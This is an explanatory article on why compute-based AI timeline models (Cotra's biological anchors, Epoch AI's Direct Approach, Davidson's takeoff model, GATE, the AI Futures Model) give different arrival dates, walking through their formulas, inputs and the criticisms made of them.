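# Why compute-based AI timeline models produce different arrival dates

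## How a compute-based model arrives at a date

A compute-based timeline model forecasts when very capable AI will arrive. The forecaster estimates how much computation developers would need to train such a system, then works out the year in which some developer will have that much. The idea goes back at least to the 1980s. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the number of operations per second in a human brain to predict in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used much the same reasoning around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

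Five more recent models extend this approach. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" compares the computation used to train an AI system with that behind the human brain. In 2023 the research group Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, which starts from the measured performance of language models. The same year Tom Davidson, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report on how AI could speed up its own development. Epoch AI wrote the code for his Full Takeoff Model and put a version online with *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch AI released another model, GATE, in 2025, and the AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model that December. All five share the same basic idea, but the dates associated with them span more than twenty years.

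| Model | Year | Headline date |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 2020 | about 2050 |
| Direct Approach | 2023 | mid-2030s |
| Full Takeoff Model | 2023 | about 2040 |
| GATE | 2025 | none (users simulate their own scenarios) |
| AI Futures Model | November 2026 update | 2027 |

Most of these dates are medians, meaning the model gives a 50% chance that the event in question will have happened by that year. Cotra calculated 2052 but rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, according to Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report. Hadshar ran the Direct Approach with Epoch AI's original default inputs in *XPT Forecasts on Some Direct Approach Model Inputs* and got a median of 2036. Accounts of the Full Takeoff Model usually give about 2040, though Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 2043.

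GATE has no headline date because Epoch AI built it as a tool for simulating "a wide range of potential scenarios" (*GATE*, 2025), and users set their own assumptions about investment, technology and the economy. According to the AI Futures Project, it gives 2034 at its median parameter values. The 2027 in the last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used the AI Futures Model alongside several simpler extrapolations. They forecast that an AI able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company will probably arrive that year, provided nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

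### The quantities in the calculation

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train an AI system. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-4, which came out in 2023, took roughly 3 × 10^25. Because these numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-4 used about 100 times as much training compute as GPT-3, a difference of two orders of magnitude.

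The arrival date depends on algorithmic progress as well as raw operations. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, as researchers find more efficient methods. According to *Takeoff Speeds Update Crunch Time*, an attempt to update Davidson's model, a developer in 2024 needed about a tenth of the compute that the same capability had required in 2022.

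Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a stated base year. It is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same performance with the base year's algorithms. In Epoch AI's documentation for GATE, a doubling of software efficiency therefore counts the same as a doubling of physical compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in training. With algorithms improving about threefold a year, *Takeoff Speeds Update Crunch Time* puts this at roughly 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP, measured against the algorithms of 2022.

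The models use different base years. Cotra states the requirement for 2020 algorithms, Davidson for 2022 algorithms and the Direct Approach for 2023 algorithms, while GATE measures software gains from 2025. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a requirement for 2020 algorithms shrinks by a factor of about 240 by 2025, or 2.4 orders of magnitude, even if estimates of the problem's difficulty haven't changed. A forecaster can count algorithmic progress as either a falling requirement or a growing supply and get the same answer, as long as it is counted only once.

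Effective compute is a simplification. Epoch AI lists among the limitations of *GATE* that it reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension, when an improvement may help a lot at one scale of training and little at another. Astral Codex Ten notes that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude between an easy task and a hard one. Still, compute-based models need some common unit to add together the effects of better algorithms and bigger data centres.

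### From missing compute to missing years

Effective compute grows through three inputs. Companies spend more on each training run, chips deliver more FLOP per dollar, and algorithms improve. The yearly growth factors multiply. From Epoch AI's data, Astral Codex Ten reports that the physical compute available for training a leading model has been growing 3.6-fold a year and the efficiency of its use 3.0-fold, which together make about 10.7-fold. (The physical figure also includes a small extra contribution from longer training runs, which Cotra and Davidson left out.)

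Suppose effective compute today is E and it grows by a factor g each year. After t years it will be E × g^t. The milestone, whatever event the model forecasts, arrives when this reaches the compute requirement R. Taking logarithms gives the formula at the core of every model in the table:

years to arrival = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ E) ÷ log₁₀ g

The model divides the number of missing orders of magnitude by the number developers gain each year. If the largest training run so far used 10^26 effective FLOP and the milestone requires 10^32, both measured against the same year's algorithms, six orders of magnitude are missing. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year in total, which is how fast physical compute alone has been growing. At that rate, developers gain 0.56 orders of magnitude a year and need about 10.8 years. At 10.7-fold a year,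 they gain 1.03 and need about 5.8 years. Counting from the end of 2026, developers reach the same milestone in 2037 at the slower rate and in 2032 at the faster one.

Even the older assumption is open to dispute. *Takeoff Speeds Update Crunch Time* puts the growth rate in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold a year and the recent rate at about 12-fold. Growth of six orders of magnitude would take 15 years at the first rate and 5.6 years at the second. The two accounts nearly agree about recent growth, but the times they give for the older model differ by more than four years.

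The same arithmetic gives the effect of an error in the compute requirement on the arrival date. Each extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and a little under one year at 10.7-fold. Two forecasters who disagree about the requirement by a factor of a thousand will therefore be more than five years apart at the slower rate and about three years apart at the faster one. Faster growth also makes all the dates earlier.

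In practice, modelers don't use a single number for every input. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* simulates the future many times, and in each run it draws a value for every uncertain input, including the requirement. For each year, it multiplies together the gain from algorithms, the investment in a training run and the FLOP that a dollar buys, and checks whether the product exceeds the requirement. The probability of arrival by 2040, for example, is the share of runs in which the product exceeds the requirement by then. The resulting distributions tend to be very wide. Cotra's model gives a 10% chance by 2031 and doesn't reach 90% until after 2100, so the single date in the table stands for a distribution that covers most of the century. The models also let growth slow as spending approaches a ceiling, which the simple formula ignores.

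### Threshold models and feedback models

Biological anchors and the Direct Approach are threshold models. In both, compute grows independently of how capable AI has become, and the milestone arrives when compute reaches the required amount. Epoch AI calls its own version "fundamentally extrapolative" because it extends past trends in hardware, software and investment. The other three are feedback models, in which partly capable AI speeds up its own progress before the milestone. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in hardware and software research, and it also attracts more investment as people see what it can do. In GATE, automation raises economic output, which leaves more to invest in the next round of AI. The AI Futures Model focuses on software research inside the AI companies.

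In the formula, g now rises with effective compute instead of staying constant, so the forecaster needs a program that steps through time and recalculates the growth rate as it goes. The earlier AI starts to help, the more time this feedback saves. If AI contributes little until the last order of magnitude, the feedback can save at most the time that stretch would have taken. Lifland and colleagues infer from estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that in November 2026 AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times the historical pace. If one reads this as 1.7 times as many orders of magnitude a year, the six in the example take about 3.4 years instead of the 5.8 they would take at the baseline growth of 10.7-fold a year. A feedback model would then add further acceleration. The estimate is for one company, and METR gave a wide range for the speedup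 there, from 1.3 to 3 times.

### Where the models can part ways

Two models that use this calculation can differ in four places. The most obvious is the requirement, because there is no agreed way to estimate it. Cotra bases estimates on the brain and on evolution, and Epoch AI's 2023 review of AI forecasts puts their full range at 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP. Covering that range would take 27 years at 10.7-fold growth a year, though Cotra's weighting of the estimates puts the answer well inside the extremes. The AI Futures Model does not use the brain. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe setting its requirement from measured trends in what AI can do, such as the length of the coding tasks it can complete or how much it speeds up engineers.

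Models can also differ in the growth rate and in the strength of the feedback. These are hard to tell apart from the dates alone because both affect the denominator of the formula. Astral Codex Ten attributes the difference between Cotra's date of 2053 and Davidson's date of 2043 to the feedback that Davidson added. That is plausible, since Davidson estimates the requirement the way Cotra did, but correcting the growth rate in Davidson's model moves its date by a similar amount.

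The remaining difference is the milestone each forecast dates. Cotra forecasts when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one that would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Davidson's date is for AI that can perform essentially all the tasks in the economy. The 2027 date is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human research team in the world and no AI. That is narrower than automating the economy and would presumably come earlier. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Epoch AI warned in its review that forecasts with different definitions of arrival should be combined with extra caution. The same caution applies to comparing entries in the last column of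 the table.

The table also compares models of different ages. In 2020, Cotra had GPT-3 as the largest example and very little data on algorithmic progress in language models. A forecaster in late 2026 starts from much larger systems, has six more years of growth to measure, and can observe some of the feedback that Davidson had to assume. Updating an old model's inputs can achieve much of what building a new model would. The Direct Approach page now shows a median of 2029, after Epoch AI revised its assumptions about investment and algorithms in October 2023. With figures from 2025, the Full Takeoff Model gives about 2030. With their original inputs, the two models' dates were about four years apart.

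## Biological anchors and a median around 2050

Ajeya Cotra's report is the standard example of a threshold model. When she posted it online in September 2020, she warned in a short note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that her numerical estimates were "very much in flux". The forecast combines an estimate of how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms and a projection of how much compute a developer could buy in each later year.

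No one had built a transformative model, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked only when a computer able to run a finished mind would become available or cheap. Cotra told the podcaster Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that such forecasts underestimated the computation needed to find the right program, which for a modern neural network is mostly the computation used in training.

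### The six anchors

Nearly all of Cotra's estimates, which she called anchors, depend on how fast the brain computes. She took that figure from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has about 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. That gives about 10^15 FLOP per second, in the middle of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17. Neurons may also compute internally, but the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this would matter only if each neuron did about a thousand times as much computation as a synapse. Cotra told Filan that the brain's speed is the most important number in the model.

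The lifetime anchor sets the requirement equal to the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Birth to age 32 is about 10^9 seconds, which at 10^15 FLOP per second comes to 10^24 FLOP, only slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-3. If that were enough, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the report, OpenAI should have reached human-level AI by accident while preparing GPT-4. Cotra raised the estimate by several orders of magnitude, to a median of about 10^28 FLOP according to Epoch AI, and gave it a weight of only 5%. She said AI models had always taken longer than people to learn a task, and she saw little time for that to change.

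The three neural-network anchors don't retrace any biological process. They estimate what it would cost to train a network about as powerful as the brain by ordinary methods. Cotra chose a network that uses 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain. A transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might save one order of magnitude, but the things people design tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than their natural counterparts. (She compared cameras with eyes.)

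A network that large would have about 10^15 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3 has about 10^11. Bigger networks need more data, and Cotra extrapolated how much more from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size, training data and performance. Astral Codex Ten gives the result as H × 10^30 FLOP, which implies about 10^14 data points. H is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience a model needs to get feedback on whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately. A model that plays the strategy game StarCraft gets it after about ten minutes, when it wins or loses, and an animal under natural selection gets one result per lifetime.

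Nobody knew which horizon a transformative model would need, so Cotra used three ranges: short (one second to about 17 minutes), medium (up to about 12 days) and long (up to about 32 years). Each range spans three orders of magnitude, as does the training compute it requires. Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, explains the choice between them in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers. A developer might train a model to write a good next sentence and then have it produce an essay by repeating that task. A short horizon is enough if scientific research also breaks into short steps; otherwise the model has to practise whole projects. According to Karnofsky, the report's technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and some thought Cotra's treatment too pessimistic.

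The genome anchor assumes a model that runs at the same speed as the other networks but has only about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and human researchers might be able to do the same. A model with fewer parameters needs less data, and if the number of data points falls in proportion, it drops from 10^14 to slightly under 10^8. But a researcher can't judge a genome until the brain has grown, so each data point lasts for years. With a horizon of 10^9 seconds, multiplying the model's speed, the number of data points and the horizon gives about 10^33 FLOP, which matches Cotra's median. She gave this anchor a 10% weight because developers don't build models like that and the nearest attempts hadn't worked well.

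The evolution anchor counts the computation of every animal with neurons since neurons first appeared. Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and by 10^5 FLOP per second for each, roughly the speed of a nematode's nervous system, to get 10^41 FLOP. Developers would need that much only if they had to repeat evolution's whole search. Cotra gave this anchor a 10% weight too.

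| Anchor | What it rests on | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | brain-scale network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 FLOP | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same, feedback within 32 years | 10^37 FLOP | 15% |
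| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Evolution | all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None | every anchor is too low | higher still | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI's guide and the weights from Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, but the three neural-network anchors add up to 65% in both sources. Astral Codex Ten lists 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP for these anchors, the low ends of their ranges, while the table gives approximate midpoints.

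### From the anchors to a date

Cotra treated the anchors as rival hypotheses. Each one has its own probability distribution over FLOP. To find the probability that an amount R is enough, the model takes each anchor's probability that R is enough, multiplies it by the anchor's weight, and adds up the results:

P(R is enough) = w₁F₁(R) + w₂F₂(R) + … + w₆F₆(R)

Here w is an anchor's weight and F is its cumulative distribution. The six weights add up to 90%. The other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low, so in 2020 no amount of compute could raise the total above 90%. Cotra reduced the 10% to 3% by 2100 to allow for breakthroughs and divided the difference among the anchors.

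Cotra told Filan that the combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's wider range of 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP presumably includes more of the thin tails. Cotra also reduced the probability of requirements that would be very cheap to meet, because somebody would almost certainly have trained a transformative model already if it cost only a million dollars. She made smaller reductions at higher costs and none at $30 billion. People who expected AI within about five years objected that she had too much faith in markets.

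The affordability side has three trends:

- **Spending.** The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. After that spending doubles every two years according to Epoch AI, or every two and a half according to Cotra's interview, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country, around 2050.
- **Hardware.** A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. The price halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
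- **Algorithms.** The requirement halves every two to three years, which later measurements suggest was too slow. Each anchor has its own limit on total progress, and Cotra said she had almost nothing to base those limits on.

A simplified version of the calculation uses only the medium-horizon anchor and a doubling time of 2.5 years for all three trends. By 2025, both hardware and algorithms have improved fourfold since 2020, so $1 billion buys about 1.6 × 10^27 effective FLOP. The anchor's median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is about 24 doublings away. The three trends together produce three doublings every 2.5 years, so effective compute reaches the median after about 20 years, in 2045. Cotra's full model gives a later median of 2052, probably in part because its trends slow down as they approach their limits.

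The full model gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that her overall estimate in 2020 was roughly 15% by 2036. Because the model estimates only when training such a system would become affordable, she thought it would overstate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, when data or regulation might hold developers back. She thought it would understate the chance further in the future, because researchers would probably have found another way to develop transformative AI by then.

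### Yudkowsky's objection

The best-known criticism of the report is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, mainly argues that the amount of computation the brain uses is almost no help in predicting how much AI will need. He notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently.

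He breaks the arrival date down into three unknowns: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate only the available computing power with any confidence. Moravec predicted the speed computers would reach in 2010, and they reached it in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

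Cotra's model includes algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky thinks a smooth trend is the wrong way to represent it. He expects researchers to switch to a new paradigm well before anyone trains a brain-sized network in the way Cotra describes. By his reckoning, her rate of progress implies that algorithms improved about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using 2006 methods could then match any 2021 system with fifty times its compute, which he finds absurd because deep networks barely worked in 2006.

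He also invokes Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, since Cotra's forecast of 2052 was 32 years away. This is the weakest part of his case, because Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts were each about 22 years out, and a regression by the forecaster Matthew Barnett fitted the law poorly until he dropped every prediction later than 2100.

### How far the replies go

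Some of Cotra's defenders replied that paradigms depend on compute. Carl Shulman argued that forecasters should give compute the most attention because the compute used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour had grown by only a few. Mark Xu suggested in the same online discussion that every algorithm has a range in which extra compute improves its performance. On this view, new algorithms extend that range, so overall progress can follow compute fairly smoothly even when the methods change.

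The evidence from computer chess is mixed. Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with the report, compared the program that won the 1995 world championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold, which favours Shulman's view. But Christiano noted that no amount of hardware can bring the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015. Yudkowsky made the same point about 2006 methods, and a model that treats algorithmic progress as a yearly reduction in the compute needed doesn't account for it.

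Another reply is that the median barely depends on the choice of anchors. It stayed close to the original when Cotra gave all six equal weight, and also when she used only the three neural-network anchors. This is partly because the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors in the table have a combined weight of 35%, so the halfway point falls in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor's 30%. A forecaster who kept only that anchor would get roughly the same median requirement.

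This answers anyone who suspects that Cotra picked the weights to get 2050, but not Yudkowsky, who rejects the brain comparison that the medium-horizon anchor depends on. He wrote, "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you." Agreement between the three neural-network anchors is weak evidence anyway, since they all use the same network size and scaling laws.

The stability is also limited to the median. Cotra told Filan that equal weights give quite different probabilities for the next five and ten years, the period her employer cared about most. Astral Codex Ten changed the weights, the spending limit, economic growth and both technology trends at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But the faster algorithms in that test partly offset the slower hardware and lower spending, and changes that all point the same way can have a larger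 effect. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, which adjusts the model and its weights, puts the most likely arrival period at 2025 to 2040.

The most persuasive defence is that the method gives a rough bound on the date, not a precise one. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. On this reading, training a huge network by trial and error is a crude method that would probably work, so its cost is a rough upper limit on the cost of transformative AI. A new paradigm would only make the date earlier. The 20-watt comparison is also weaker against this version of the argument, because developers had good evidence that adding computation improves AI models and no comparable reason to aim for a particular wattage.

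Yudkowsky responded that the crude method would probably fail. He guessed that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. If so, the compute needed to train it would not be an upper limit on anything. Later evidence has favored Cotra on this point, and Astral Codex Ten concluded in 2026 that she was right about scaling but wrong about the date.

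Yudkowsky was right that the report's dates were probably too late, although he admitted that this was a separate claim based on his own views. If biology gives no information about how much compute AI requires, it can't show that Cotra's estimate is too high. An upper limit doesn't determine a median either. Cotra used the middle of her distribution as her median because she thought the reasons to expect AI earlier roughly balanced the reasons to expect it later. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

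## The Direct Approach and a date in the mid-2030s

Epoch AI's Direct Approach keeps the threshold structure of Cotra's model but estimates the compute requirement differently. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) objected that the six biological anchors together produce a distribution more than 20 orders of magnitude wide. They also thought the distribution was hard to test, because it covers only human-level AI and not the weaker systems that come first. They proposed extrapolating how well language models predict text, which developers already measure.

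A model that predicted scientific papers perfectly could also write papers that nobody could tell from a scientist's. Epoch AI's researchers took this ability as a strong sign that AI could automate research, and they expected automated research to be transformative. But perfect prediction would take infinite compute, so they needed to decide how close to perfect is close enough. They judge this by how much of a model's writing an expert could read before recognizing that a machine wrote it.

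### From prediction error to FLOP

The calculation starts with a scaling law. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted their losses with the formula

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink and the loss approaches E, the irreducible loss. Barnett and Besiroglu treat E as the randomness in human writing that no predictor could remove.

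Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so each compute budget C has a best split between a bigger model and more data. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives the excess loss at the best split as

L − E ≈ 1070 ÷ C^0.154

For GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the excess loss comes to about 0.14 per token. Because the exponent is small, halving it takes about 100 times as much compute.

The next step turns excess loss into a length of text. Imagine an ideal judge who reads a text one token at a time and starts with even odds on whether a human or the model wrote it. The judge knows how probable each token would be from either source. If a token is twice as probable from the model, the odds that the model wrote the text double. The judge stops when the odds reach some level r, such as 10 to 1. On average, each token of human text moves the logarithm of the odds by exactly the excess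 loss, so the judge needs about ln r ÷ (L − E) tokens. With GPT-4's excess loss and odds of 10 to 1, that is about 17 tokens, or one sentence. (The proof assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text, which is only roughly true.)

Real judges are much worse at this, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence in each token by a constant s, the slowdown factor. A judge with a slowdown of 10 needs ten times as much text, and Liu calculates that GPT-4 could hold out against such a judge for about 170 tokens. If k is the length of text over which a transformative model must pass as human, the whole chain reduces to

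k ≈ s × ln r × C^0.154 ÷ 1070

or, solved for the compute requirement,

C ≈ (1070 × k ÷ (s × ln r))^6.5

Epoch AI based k on the length of a scientific paper, which it put at about 5,600 tokens. Its 80% interval for k runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the middle of that distribution is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers. With k at 21,000 tokens, a slowdown of 53 and odds of 10 to 1, the formula gives about 10^34 FLOP. The excess loss would have to fall to about 0.006, less than a twentieth of GPT-4's. *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), Convergence Analysis' walk-through of the method, reports a median of about 10^36 FLOP from Epoch AI's code. That code draws the inputs from probability distributions and uses a more exact formula for when the judge stops.

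The scaling law itself may be inaccurate. DeepMind used it to design Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a requirement of 10^34 FLOP extends the law more than ten orders of magnitude beyond that model. In April 2024, Epoch AI's researchers tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit from the data points in a published chart and concluded that the published constants didn't match the data. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into the code, the median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP.

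### The slowdown factor

A larger slowdown factor, which means people are worse at spotting machine-written text, makes the model predict an earlier arrival of transformative AI. Nobody had measured the factor, so Epoch AI polled its own staff. The result was a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve) with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290.

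The exponent of 6.5 in the formula magnifies this uncertainty. If k stays at 21,000 tokens, a slowdown of 290 gives a requirement of roughly 10^29 FLOP, and a slowdown of 9.84 gives roughly 10^39. The poll alone therefore spreads the requirement across nearly ten orders of magnitude, and the uncertainty about k widens the range further. These two guesses remove much of the precision that a scaling law seems to offer over brain analogies.

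Researchers could measure the slowdown, though, unlike the weights on Cotra's anchors. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a machine wrote it. The experimenters would pay them for speed and for being right about 90% of the time, then compare them with the ideal judge. Liu argued that this would be hard in practice because the ideal judge has to know how probable a phrase is in human writing, even if the phrase appears nowhere in the sample of human text. Liu suggested having people distinguish between two language models instead, because the probabilities are then known.

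Liu also estimated the slowdown from an online game called "Human or Not?", in which players chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They were right 60–70% of the time after reading perhaps 30 to 50 tokens. Comparing this with what an ideal judge would learn from the same amount of GPT-4's text implies a slowdown of 5 to 14. The estimate is crude, partly because the game used several bots and only GPT-4 had a usable compute figure. The players were members of the public, and trained experts would presumably be faster, so their slowdown would be even smaller.

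If the slowdown is about 10 instead of 53, the requirement increases about 50,000-fold. Convergence Analysis tested how such changes affect the date, using a version of Epoch AI's model with a median of 2033. Changing the 80% interval for the slowdown from 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved the median to 2039, and an interval of 2–5 moved it to 2076. Liu's range lies between the two. Making the required text ten times longer moved the median to 2057.

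### A soft upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu present the requirement as an upper bound on the compute needed, because passing as human is sufficient for competence but not necessary. A program can play the board game Go very well and still make moves that no person would make. Developers may also find a way to automate research that takes less compute than training a model to imitate people's writing. The bound is "soft" because it holds only for given parameter values, and even then Epoch AI was only reasonably confident in it.

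A forecast needs a central estimate, so Epoch AI shrinks the distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, roughly the largest training run when it built the model. It multiplies each requirement's distance from that point, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30 and 10^39 becomes 10^35. The fraction is a judgement call. Epoch AI justified the adjustment by arguing that the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as models like today's remained the dominant kind of AI. In *A compute based framework for thinking about the future*, Barnett's own estimate centres on about 10^32 FLOP after a downward adjustment of a few orders of magnitude.

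Epoch AI made another adjustment because the formula gave some probability to requirements that developers had already met. By 2023 they had trained models with about 10^25 FLOP, and none was transformative. Barnett and Besiroglu rejected the simplest correction, which was to delete everything below 10^25 and rescale the rest, because the probability would then jump from zero to a substantial value at exactly 10^25. If 10^25 FLOP was not enough, there is reason to doubt that slightly more would be.

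Their solution treats the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow. If the requirement is T and developers are training models with C FLOP, the expected number of arrivals per year is (C ÷ T)^0.3. The model then lowers the probability of each requirement to reflect that transformative AI did not arrive during eight years of runs at about 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. Before rescaling, a requirement of 10^25 keeps about a fifth of its original probability, one of 10^27 keeps about two-thirds, and one of 10^30 keeps about 95%. Developers have since trained larger models, so a rerun today would lower the probability of low requirements further.

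### The dates

With the original defaults, Hadshar got a median of 2036, a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. Inputs from a forecasting tournament gave later dates. The revised version on Epoch AI's page has a median of 2029 and gives a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. It doesn't reach 90% until 2084, because limits on spending and algorithmic progress keep some simulated futures below the compute requirement for decades.

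The poll figures for the slowdown have barely changed since the original report in February 2023, so the move from 2036 to 2029 probably comes mostly from the supply of compute and is weak evidence of how difficult transformative AI is.

A calculation by Liu illustrates how much assumptions about compute supply matter. Using a slowdown of 10 and a paper of about 4,000 words, Liu found that a model would need about two billion times GPT-4's training compute, which would cost about 200 years of world economic output at GPT-4's compute price. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT. But the estimate leaves out cheaper chips and better algorithms. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would rise by those 9.3 orders of magnitude in about nine years, or by about 2032. Some of that growth comes from higher spending, which can't continue indefinitely.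 Still, Liu's requirement, which looks absurd at GPT-4's compute price, is about the same size as the one behind Epoch AI's forecast.

### Matching text and doing the work

The most serious doubt about the method is whether a model that can write like a scientist can do a scientist's job. Research involves proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and collecting data, and a paper is only the final product. Barnett acknowledged this in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), a blog post introducing the approach, and replied that good, non-fraudulent papers presumably come from a process that carries out all the necessary steps. If the model had a weakness that human scientists don't share, it would show in the model's papers, and a judge could use it to tell them from human ones.

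This argument is convincing for an ideal judge but less so for the human judge in the formula. Barnett and Besiroglu show that a slowdown of s is equivalent to noticing only 1/s of the available evidence. At the median slowdown of 53, the judge misses about 98% of it. A paper describing an experiment that never took place can read just like an honest one, and the judge could easily miss the evidence that distinguishes them. A model might therefore pass as human for 21,000 tokens without being able to do the research, in which case the requirement isn't an upper bound. A more careful judge would fix this but would also mean a smaller slowdown and a much larger requirement.

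Barnett called the interpretation of loss "somewhat dubious" and said the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting. Its appeal was that it could be tested on tasks AI had already mastered. Researchers could use it to predict how much compute a model needs to play chess or Go at a human level, then compare the prediction with the compute developers actually used.

Loss is being debated again because of proposals to use it to limit the pace of AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text. Pachocki therefore wants developers to use perplexity, another way of expressing loss, as a shared measure of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that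 loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't capture the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn to solve science problems and write code.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much of the improvement in capabilities pretraining loss leaves out. It compares open-weight reasoning models, whose developers publish their parameters. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight reasoning models overall (95% confidence interval 35–75%). Ivanov wasn't sure that the result would apply to the leading companies' unpublished models. If it does, developers could reach a given level of ability at a higher loss each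 year, and the Direct Approach would overestimate the compute they need by a growing margin.

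## Davidson's takeoff model and a date around 2040

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model sets the compute requirement the way Cotra's model does, but adds the feedback that her model and the Direct Approach leave out. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) mainly estimates the length of takeoff, which Davidson defines as the time between AI that could do a fifth of human cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. The simulation behind this estimate also produces an arrival date.

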